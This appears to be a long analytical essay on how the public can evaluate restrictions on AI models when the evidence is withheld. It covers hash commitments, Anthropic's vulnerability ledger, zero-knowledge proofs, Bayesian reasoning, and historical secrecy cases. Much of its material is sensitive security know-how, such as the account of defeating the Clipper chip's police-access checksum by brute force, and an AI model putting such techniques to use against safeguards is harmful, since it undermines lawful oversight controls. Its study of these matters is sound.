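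An agency needs to add a long string of random characters to a short document before hashing it. Otherwise, if it published the hash of a pathogen's name, anyone could hash the names of a few hundred pathogens and see which one matched.

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable, it could have published a hash of whatever assessment it had that day without revealing anything about the jailbreak. Members of Congress could later have asked to see the assessment in private and used the hash to confirm that officials had not written it afterwards.

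### Anthropic's sealed files

Anthropic used hashes in April 2026 to support its decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but more than 99% had no fix yet, so Anthropic could describe very few. The company published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way around a smartphone's lock screen. It promised to publish each file within 135 days of telling the affected software's developers about the flaw.

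On 17 July, a copy of the announcement showed all 15 hashes and none of the files. Anthropic had not necessarily broken its promise, because 135 days from the announcement ended on 20 August. Some of the flaws have probably become public in another way. In April Anthropic described a flaw in an unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' data separate, and a flaw it has since disclosed in Firecracker, a program of that type, seems to match. But readers can't confirm the match against a hash unless Anthropic publishes the original file.

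In May Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of hashes, described in *About this dashboard* (2026). Until Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic then adds severity ratings, and later the name of the program and the type of flaw. At that point anyone can usually download the report and check it against the hash. Each report also contains a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the description without the code.

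The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash, so copies made by other people are better evidence of timing. Openwall (2026), a site about software security, recorded in May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries.

By 2 November it had 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the security company VulnCheck's count of them by status.

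| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The public can therefore check only a small part of what Anthropic has committed to. That part includes some serious flaws, such as one in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers forge security certificates. For most of the 4,866, outsiders have little more than a hash, a date and some severity ratings.

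VulnCheck's November update, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is too harsh in calling the low number of fixes a "staggering failure". Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws with a published fix. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, whereas VulnCheck used only the ledger's "fixed" label. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. The number of fixes depends largely on how quickly volunteers can repair their software, so it is little evidence of whether the flaws are real.

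### What the hashes can't settle

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided better evidence about accuracy by publishing his assessment of 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not finished assessing nine. Hashes of the reports would not have shown that those 19 were mistaken.

Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966. A real flaw counts as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it. More than 30,000 findings have no hash in the ledger, so the public has only Anthropic's count for those. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to the shortage of people to check them.

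People can also cheat by choosing which hashes to open. A fortune-teller could publish hashes of two opposite predictions about an election and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash from its ledger, so readers can see how many remain unopened. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, only the hash and date remain. The reason may be innocent, such as an edit that gave the report a new hash, but outsiders usually can't tell why an entry was withdrawn.

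A hash also cannot show what the author left out. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained in April that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and did not know how often Mythos Preview had wrongly flagged safe code. The first 15 hashes did not address this complaint, but Anthropic's later figures partly do.

### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography can also show that a secret test produced a particular score. The usual tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls are different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks Ann whether he did. If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

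$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

For an AI model, the tester would publish hashes of the weights, the questions and the program that marks the answers. The tester would then run the test and generate a proof that the model scored, say, 62% on those questions when marked by that program. Anyone could check the proof without seeing any of the three files. If the developer later released the weights, users could confirm that they had the model that was tested.

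Generating such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, so the method is hard to use on the largest models. The test can instead run in a protected area of a chip, which signs a record of the files used. This takes less computing power, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

Either method would prove that the test took place, but not that the questions were good. Neither could cover a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, because no computer can prove what people did in a laboratory. Both methods are also better at showing danger than safety, since a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try hard.

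### Publishing after a delay

Security researchers have long shared dangerous information with the affected software's developers before making it public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is a recent example. Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The delay could be short because no working product was at risk.

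A delay is more convincing if the author can't keep extending it. Under its policy on software flaws, Anthropic aims to publish a flaw after 90 days or once a fix is out, whichever comes first. But the company generally waits 45 days after a fix before giving full technical details, can allow 14 extra days when maintainers are making progress, and may change the deadlines in exceptional cases. In June, Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten entries had passed the 90-day mark without being revealed. These exceptions are sensible, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell a justified delay from a broken promise.

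A government that restricted a model on secret hacking evidence could publish a hash of the evidence with the order, name a date for releasing the evidence, and let an outside reviewer decide on any extension.

### Which methods suit biology?

| Method | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | Good: old flaws closely resemble new ones | Useful, but the gap between screen and laboratory is wide |
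| Comparison with existing tools | Good: testers can run the attacks | Good, but slow if it requires a laboratory |
| Public scores, private questions | Good | Good, if experts vouch for the questions |
| Hash now, document later | Good: fixes usually make publication safe | Mainly useful for later checks by trusted reviewers |
| Proof that a test took place | Promising: a computer can often check whether an attack works | Limited to tests that a computer can mark |
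| Publication after a delay | Good | Poor for methods, reasonable for policy reasoning |

Unlike the details of a software flaw that has been fixed, instructions for making a pathogen rarely become safe to publish, so officials who publish a hash of biological evidence might never be able to release the file itself. A court or review panel could still use the hash years later to confirm that officials had not changed the file.

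Advocates of restriction in biology must therefore rely mostly on proxies, comparisons and scores. Laboratory trials are the most convincing of these but take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A government could run such trials regularly and use quick screen tests to see whether a new open-weight model was clearly stronger than the last one novices had tried in a laboratory. If it was, officials would have a publishable reason to ask for a delay while they ran another trial, though they would not yet have proof that the model was dangerous.

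## What was found when earlier secret justifications were opened?

Governments sometimes open their secret files, usually long after the dispute has ended, and outsiders can then compare the evidence with what officials said about it. The best-documented American cases concern military secrets and encryption. Biologists had a similar dispute over influenza in 2011, and OpenAI started the first such dispute over an AI model in 2019.

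### The bomber crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report, but the Air Force refused. Its secretary stated under oath that the plane had been on a confidential mission, and its top lawyer swore that handing over the report would seriously hamper national security. The lawyer offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified.

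The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so that he could check the claim. It declined, so he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved, and the widows won $225,000. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result, also without reading the report. The Court saw a "reasonable danger" that the report mentioned the secret equipment, and held that in such a case a judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. It also thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the survivors. The widows later settled for $170,000. American courts still rely on *Reynolds* when the government invokes the *state secrets privilege*, its right to keep military and diplomatic secrets out of court.

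In early 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned on the internet that the government had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered this one. The report gave no details of the secret equipment, but it described the Air Force's mistakes. According to *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* (Stephens, 2003), the Air Force had ignored orders to modify the plane's exhaust assembly, where the fire apparently started, and had not properly briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. The trade newsletter Stephens wrote for went through the papers and found nothing obviously sensitive.

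The families sued for fraud and lost. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, wrote for the appeals court that they had to show the sworn statements could not be read as true. The secretary had objected to disclosing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" referred to the bomber, the objection covered a report on why the engine caught fire, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way at the time. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the report contained real secrets about the mission. Aldisert noted, however, that the report named the electronics squadron and the altitude the mission required, and that judges could hardly know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

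The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, a brief opposing the families' last appeal, adds that the trial court thought details of the B-29's faults and their remedies could have helped an enemy. This is plausible for 1948. But the brief also says there is no indication that engine fires on B-29s were classified, and that the government had argued mainly for a general power to withhold documents, partly so that airmen would speak frankly after accidents. The government's earlier brief to the Supreme Court spent only a few pages on military secrets, although it won the case on that argument.

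The officials claimed secrecy for far too much of the report, though nobody has proved that they lied. They could have blacked out the squadron, the altitude and the engineering details and still released the finding that the Air Force had skipped a required modification. A judge who read the report in private would probably have noticed this. The White House made a similar all-or-nothing claim in October 2026 when it withheld every page of its framework for reviewing AI models.

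### The two versions of the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on going to war with Iraq, the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that took its main findings from a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the public saw parts of it only after the invasion. The table shows some of the differences between the two documents, several of them taken from the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004).

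| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, and could potentially use them against the US homeland |
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess" that Iraq has started again | Iraq has started again |
| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but little specific information | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
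| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for a nuclear programme; the Energy Department disagrees | Most specialists think so; some disagree |
| When Iraq would use its weapons | Low confidence; attacks on the United States more likely if the regime feared for its survival | Nothing |

The official in charge of the public paper later said he had told his staff to avoid "we" for reasons of style, since he didn't know whether the paper would name an author. That may be true, but the paper could still have expressed doubt with a phrase such as "analysts judge". A public paper on the same subject in 1998 used "we" only once and expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

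The tubes are a better test of whether secrecy was necessary. Four agencies had weighed all the available intelligence on them and split two against two. One of the sceptics was the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts. Officials said they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public, because Iraq might learn which cover story American analysts would believe. That worry would have been reasonable if the paper had not already printed the cover story, that the tubes were for conventional weapons. The paper left out only who believed it and how many did, which would have helped American readers far more than Iraq.

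The Carnegie Endowment notes that the public paper also dropped a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, which would have made Iraq look more dangerous. So some of the omissions may have been honest attempts to protect sources. But the editing also removed most of the signs of uncertainty, which are usually among the safest things to publish.

Much of the classified estimate was also wrong, so publishing all of it would not have been enough. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found the estimate's main judgments overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Members of Congress who read the secret version would have learned about the doubts but could still have been badly misinformed. Someone has to compare the public summary with the secret document, as METR did with Anthropic's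 risk report, and also compare the secret document with the raw evidence.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority decrypt them. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Cryptographers asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not inspect. The government invited 11 outside experts to examine it, but six declined. Those who accepted had to obtain security clearances and publish their findings without revealing how the cipher worked.

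The other five experts had about five weeks for the review. They were well qualified, though one was also working on the AT&T telephone that would contain the chip. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and they ran some tests on the NSA's computers. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's earlier evaluation.

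Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, reached three conclusions. The first concerned an attacker who simply tries every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 only after

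$$24 \times 1.5 = 36 \text{ years}.$$

They also found no significant risk that someone could break Skipjack with a shortcut instead of trying every key. They concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if an attacker knew how it worked. They said the government needed to keep it secret for other reasons, such as stopping people from building devices that used the cipher without giving police access.

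Outsiders could test the last two conclusions after the NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes a shortcut against a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. The shortcut was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. So the five experts were right, although the safety margin was thinner than their report suggested. When Biham and colleagues removed three of the 320 operations of one kind, they could break the cipher in seconds on a personal computer.

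The flaw was in the part of the chip that gave police access. Before each encrypted conversation, the chip sent a packet of data from which police could recover the key, and the chip at the other end would not work until it received a valid packet. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls testing this safeguard as a young researcher at AT&T, using a card that the NSA had given him. He found that it depended on a 16-bit checksum, which has only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values. A user's computer could try made-up packets until one passed, and the user could then use the strong cipher without police being able to recover the key.

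The NSA had agreed that Blaze could publish, and the story reached the front page of the New York Times in 1994. NIST pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that his method did not weaken users' privacy and was too slow for ordinary telephone calls. It also wrote that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat police access with enough effort. The government had apparently known about the weakness without telling the public, who learned of it from Blaze.

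The five experts had heard a briefing about these packets, but their report covered only the cipher. They promised a final report on the rest of the system, which does not seem to have appeared. Their approval of the cipher was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it for approval of Clipper as a whole. Similarly, a panel might correctly confirm that an AI model's secret answers about a pathogen were accurate, and the public might take this as support for a ban, even if the panel had never considered whether a novice could have found the same answers in a library.

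### Could people argue about encryption without the secrets?

Critics of Clipper were often told that they would change their minds if they knew what officials knew. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Thirteen of the 16 members of the council's committee received clearances and classified briefings. In the committee's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the cleared members concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without classified material. They said the secrets mattered in particular operations but were not essential to the main arguments on either side.

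This finding was more useful than a statement that the secret evidence was genuine, because an official who says "if you only knew" is making a claim about what an informed person would think. The committee tested that claim by informing 13 sceptical outsiders and asking them what they thought. The committee also recommended loosening export controls on encryption and advised the government not to push systems like Clipper aggressively.

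The government relaxed its export rules by the end of the decade. According to Blaze, police encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official report for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. This supports the committee's view that the country could tolerate strong encryption. The wiretap figures are weak evidence about foreign intelligence, which much of the classified material presumably concerned, and outsiders still can't check whether the committee judged that material correctly.

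Biological uplift may be a harder case than encryption. People argued about encryption largely because they valued privacy, security and policing differently, and a secret briefing doesn't settle that. But whether to restrict a particular model may depend on one fact, such as whether it gets novices past a difficult laboratory step. If the only good evidence on that is secret, a cleared committee might have to report that the public can't properly debate the question without it, which would also be useful to know.

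### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two groups of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wrote papers on how they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, read both papers in full. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

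The board had several reasons. The new versions were clearer about the danger, and Fouchier explained in his that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. Members also heard more about how the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds, and received a classified briefing. The government had not found a workable way to send the missing details to the scientists and officials who needed them, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law.

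One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. He might have been right, and the 12 to 6 vote shows that several experts who had seen everything were still worried. The public could see the vote and read some of the dissent, which is more than it has had in most disputes over AI models.

The board's first recommendation, to redact, lasted only about three months even though its members had full access, and critics of redaction can fairly point this out. But it would have been odd for the members not to reconsider after reading clearer papers. Their caution had left them free to do so, because the board could move from redaction to publication but not back, just as a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. The first recommendation was weaker on practical matters, because it relied on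 a nonexistent system for sharing the redacted details. Anyone who proposes to give the withheld half of a biology report only to trusted laboratories should arrange the sharing first.

No one is publicly known to have misused either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but people attempt biological attacks so rarely that there would probably be no known misuse even if publication had increased the risk.

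### The elliptic-curve seeds

Secrecy can also make innocent conduct look guilty. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Anyone who knew of a hidden weakness in a curve could break the encryption. Valsorda explains that the designers tried to rule this out by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function and using the output to define each curve. Nobody can work backwards from a hash, so the designers could not simply have picked a weak curve and found a seed to match.

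If the NSA had known of a weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until one produced a weak curve, then published only that seed. People could rule this out only if they knew where the seeds came from. The seeds reportedly came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, in 1997, and neither the NSA nor NIST explained them.

*Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) repeats the usual story that Solinas had hashed a phrase and could not remember it when he later tried to clear the matter up. By then people had good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC. Valsorda offered a bounty for the phrase, and volunteers searched for it for three years.

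On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting point from a computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda reproduced the result and announced that the bounty had been claimed. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't completely rule one out, because the NSA could in theory have rerun the generator until it got a seed it liked.

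The critics had been right that the unexplained seeds proved nothing, but those who went on to infer a backdoor were probably wrong. The NSA could have avoided most of this in 1997 by writing down how it made the seeds, since publishing a few lines about a random number generator would not have helped an attacker. The record disappeared, and even an insider's recollection misled people. Agencies that choose secret thresholds or test questions for AI models could make the same mistake. They should record their method when they make these choices, and publish a hash of the record if they can't publish the record itself.

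### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or impersonate others. It published a paper, some sample texts and the weights of a much smaller version. OpenAI disclosed that the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, was the best of ten attempts.

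This case differs from the others because OpenAI had no secret proof of danger to reveal. Anyone could see from the samples that GPT-2 wrote fluently. The claim that people would do serious harm with it was a forecast, and OpenAI admitted it was not sure it had made the right decision.

The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while several universities studied the risks. That month it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's writing as only slightly more credible than that of the August version. By November, two students from Brown University had trained a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of computing, and published its weights. The restriction had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

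The fears about GPT-2 were too strong for that model, and people who distrust warnings about AI often cite it as a false alarm. But OpenAI could see little of what people did with copies on their own computers, so it might have missed some misuse. Staged release also worked as intended, since the company learned something from each version before it published the next, and being wrong meant a delay of a few months. The lasting damage may have been to OpenAI's credibility. A developer that warns about a weak model will find it harder to persuade anyone about a strong one, particularly if it can't show the evidence the second time.

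### Why failures are easier to find

Secrecy hid something embarrassing or misleading in the Reynolds and Iraq cases, but the claims about Skipjack's strength held up. Such cases are not a reliable guide to how often secret justifications are wrong. Loether kept looking for the accident report because her father had died in the crash, and journalists wrote about the report because it made the Air Force look bad. Few people look for the file behind a secret claim that nobody disputes, and newspapers seldom report that an old assessment was correct.

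Suppose a government makes 100 secret claims, 90 sound and 10 unsound. Five of the unsound claims eventually become public, but only three of the sound ones do. People who see only those eight might conclude that most secret claims are unsound, although 90% were sound. Sound claims about weapons are especially likely to stay secret, because the evidence for them may still be dangerous decades later.

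Opened cases can also understate the problem, because an agency that exaggerates may destroy its records or keep them classified, so some of the worst failures never become public. Stephens reported an estimate that the US government had invoked the state secrets privilege about two dozen times in the fifty years after Reynolds. The single accident report from Reynolds is very little evidence about the documents in the other cases.

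A government could measure its own error rate by choosing old secret assessments at random, having historians with security clearances check them, and publishing how many were right. Within a few years it could include assessments of AI models, since many of the hacking claims will be safe to check by then.

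## How much should an outsider believe a claim whose evidence is withheld?

Nobody appears to have audited a random sample of old secret assessments, so outsiders have to estimate how often claims based on withheld evidence are true. An agency's announcement that it has proof it can't show is itself some evidence, because agencies presumably make such announcements more often when a model is dangerous than when it is harmless.

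### The claim as evidence

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model seriously helps people make weapons. Suppose also that an agency will announce that it has secret evidence of the danger 80% of the time if the model does help, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, which for this announcement is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

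Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 give serious uplift and 900 don't. The agency makes its announcement about 80 of the dangerous models and 180 of the harmless ones. Of the 260 models it warns about, 80 are dangerous, or about 31%. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{4}{9},$$

and odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13.

An outsider who started at 10% should therefore move to about 31%. The announcement has tripled the probability that the claim is true, but the claim is still more likely to be false. A critic who says that unseen evidence proves nothing is right that the announcement doesn't settle the matter. But it should leave an outsider's belief unchanged only if the likelihood ratio is 1, which means the agency would be just as likely to warn about a harmless model as a dangerous one.

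The result depends heavily on how often the agency raises false alarms. If it warned about only 2% of harmless models, a warning would raise the probability from 10% to 82%. If it warned about 60% of them, the probability would rise to only 13%. An agency that expects more blame for a missed attack than for a needless restriction will probably raise more false alarms, even if its staff are all honest.

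An outsider's initial belief matters just as much. With the original likelihood ratio of 4, someone who first gave the claim a 1% chance of being true ends at about 4%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 80%, though both have reasoned correctly from the same announcement. Public evidence can bring their initial beliefs closer, which is one reason to run laboratory trials with harmless viruses even if the trials can't settle the question.

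### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer then reads the secret file. The table shows how far two different reviewers would move an outsider who had reached 31%.

| Reviewer | Confirms true claims | Confirms false claims | Belief if the reviewer confirms | Belief if the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 38% | 7% |

The lenient reviewer is slightly better at recognising true claims, but their approval is very weak evidence because they also approve most false ones. Their rejection is strong evidence against a claim because they rarely reject anything. A news report that "an independent expert confirmed the danger" omits the most important number, which is how often that expert confirms false claims.

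Outsiders can get some idea of how often a reviewer approves false claims from the reviewer's published disagreements. A government could also measure this by mixing a few invented files in with the real ones and publishing how many the reviewer approved, as airports test their screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanners. The invented files would have to be as convincing as the false claims that reach a reviewer, which are harder to spot than ordinary mistakes because they have already convinced the agency's own staff.

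An agency can also get the public to accept restrictions on harmless models without lying, by tuning its test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the public will accept a restriction on any model with at least a 50% chance of being dangerous. The agency designs a test that flags all 100 dangerous models and 100 of the 900 harmless ones. Half of the flagged models are dangerous, so the public accepts restrictions on all 200. People who can see the test's design can at least ask for a more accurate test, but if the design is secret, they can't tell whether the false alarms were unavoidable.

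### What silence shows

Economists have studied what people should conclude when someone trying to persuade them withholds information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can reveal or conceal each one but can't misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. Milgrom showed that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the buyer's decision. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same result independently.

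Suppose the strength of each claimant's evidence is graded from 1 to 10. Claimants with a 10 publish, because readers would otherwise confuse them with weaker claimants. Readers then know that anyone still silent has at most a 9, so claimants with a 9 publish for the same reason. This continues down the scale until only claimants with a 1 remain, and they gain nothing by publishing. Readers should therefore treat silence as a sign of the weakest possible evidence.

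Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. But a buyer who reasons correctly can't be too optimistic on average. Since the buyer's opinion is never too low, and isn't too high on average, it must be right every time.

Hotz and Xiao point out that this result requires a way to disclose verifiable information at almost no cost. Publishing weapons evidence may not meet the cost condition, because it can do great harm. Milgrom also assumed that the buyer could detect when the salesman was hiding something, and suggested that later work might drop the assumption.

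*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models investors who don't know whether a silent company manager is hiding bad news or has no news to give. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same to investors as managers with no news. Silence is still a bad sign, but less bad than Grossman and Milgrom's result implies.

A claimant whose strong evidence is too dangerous to publish is in much the same position as Dye's manager with no news, because neither has anything to show. Suppose 100 claimants have strong evidence, 100 have weak evidence, and a share $q$ of the strong evidence is unpublishable. Everyone with publishable strong evidence publishes it. Everyone with weak evidence stays silent and cites safety. The chance that a silent claimant has strong evidence is then

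$$\frac{100q}{100q + 100} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If 90% of strong evidence is unpublishable, 90 of the 100 claimants with strong evidence stay silent, along with all 100 with weak evidence. The chance that a silent claimant has strong evidence is then 47%, barely below the 50% that readers started with, so they learn almost nothing from silence. If only 20% is unpublishable, the chance falls to 17%.

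The same correction applies to the agency whose announcement raised the probability of danger to 31%. If 90% of strong evidence on the subject is unpublishable, the agency's failure to publish any lowers the probability only to 29%. If 20% is unpublishable, the probability falls to 8%, which is lower than before the announcement.

How much silence should count therefore depends on the subject. For nuclear weapons, $q$ is probably close to 1 because so much of the evidence is Restricted Data. For a software flaw, $q$ starts high and drops once customers have installed the fix.

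For biology, readers should consider each part of the evidence separately. A missing transcript is little reason to doubt the claim. But if an agency also withholds the number of participants and the comparison group's score, readers should suspect that the trial was small or that the comparison group did nearly as well.

### Where the silence models go wrong

Real agencies often fail to publish things that would help their case. A lawyer may advise against it, or nobody may have the job of separating the harmless pages from the rest. Suppose $q$ is 20%, but only half of the publishable strong evidence is published. Then 60 of the 100 claimants with strong evidence are silent, and the chance that a silent claimant has strong evidence is 38% instead of 17%. The NSA's unexplained elliptic-curve seeds are a reason for caution about inferring too much from silence, because Grossman and Milgrom's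 reasoning would have pointed to a backdoor.

Readers can infer less from the silence of an agency that never publishes anything, which gives secretive agencies an undeserved advantage. But such an agency also gives readers no successes to judge it by.

In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) sought to explain why managers disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest. Dye called information *proprietary* if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings. Hazardous evidence is similar in that publication itself does damage. However, a firm that reveals a trade secret bears the loss itself, whereas a published pathogen recipe would harm the public. Outsiders therefore also have to ask how much the claimant cares about the public or fears blame.

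A reviewer can help even by confirming only that the evidence is too dangerous to publish. Suppose this is true of 90 of the 100 strong files and 30 of the 100 weak ones. If a reliable reviewer confirms it for a claimant who withholds evidence, the chance that the evidence is strong rises from 47% to 75%. Correct instructions are both hazardous and good evidence of danger, so confirming the hazard partly confirms the claim. Review also gives claimants with weak evidence less reason to cite safety as grounds for withholding it, since a reviewer could expose them.

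Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A reader can reasonably make the same assumption about a report that quotes three alarming test results out of twenty, provided the other seventeen were safe to publish. If the authors withheld some because they were hazardous, those results may be more alarming than the three quoted.

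### Depending on experts

People often believe things on other people's evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig argued that a person who has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reasons to hold it. If he is right, critics can't reject a claim about a model merely because they haven't seen the evidence.

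But a reader who trusts a physicist also relies on other physicists, who can read the paper and are eager to find mistakes in it. Secrecy prevents most of those people from checking the evidence. Hardwig later stressed that trust in experts depends on their character as well as their competence, including whether they know the limits of their own knowledge. An intelligence analyst may be honest and skilled but not know how much microbiology a student can learn from YouTube.

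Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, took up the harder case in which experts disagree and a layperson has to choose between them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
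- their track records

Secrecy most damages an outsider's ability to judge the experts' arguments. Goldman thought laypeople could still learn something from how well an expert answers objections, even if they couldn't follow the technical argument, though he recognised that answering well may only show skill at debating. Officials can answer many objections without revealing anything hazardous. Members of Congress sent the Commerce Department twelve questions about Fable and apparently got no public reply. The department's silence on the questions it could have answered safely was a reason to doubt its case.

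Goldman was wary of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru was wrong. In the example of the strict reviewer, a second, equally strict reviewer who independently agreed would raise the probability from 80% to 97%, but one who always copies the first would leave it at 80%. The long list of signatures against the Fable order likewise added little evidence about the Amazon report, which almost none of the signatories had read.

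Outsiders can still use experts' credentials fairly well to judge a claim whose evidence is secret, as long as they know who the experts are. An agency that hides its reviewers' names prevents this and makes it harder to check the reviewers for conflicts of interest. It could publish their qualifications and past employers without naming them, though determined readers might work out who they were.

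Track records are the most promising of the five because some secret claims eventually become checkable. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look up on the predicted day. Outsiders can often check claims about hacking in this way once a fix is out, but they can seldom check biological claims. They may never get a clear test of a forecast that a model will soon help terrorists, because a decade without an attack could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the precautions worked. Success in one field also transfers only partly to another, so an agency with a fine record on software flaws deserves somewhat less trust on biological viruses.

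### Claims against interest

People usually believe a claim more readily when the speaker loses something by making it. American courts apply a version of this idea when they admit some statements that went against an absent witness's own interests, although they generally ban hearsay. In terms of likelihood ratios, people seldom make such a claim when it is false.

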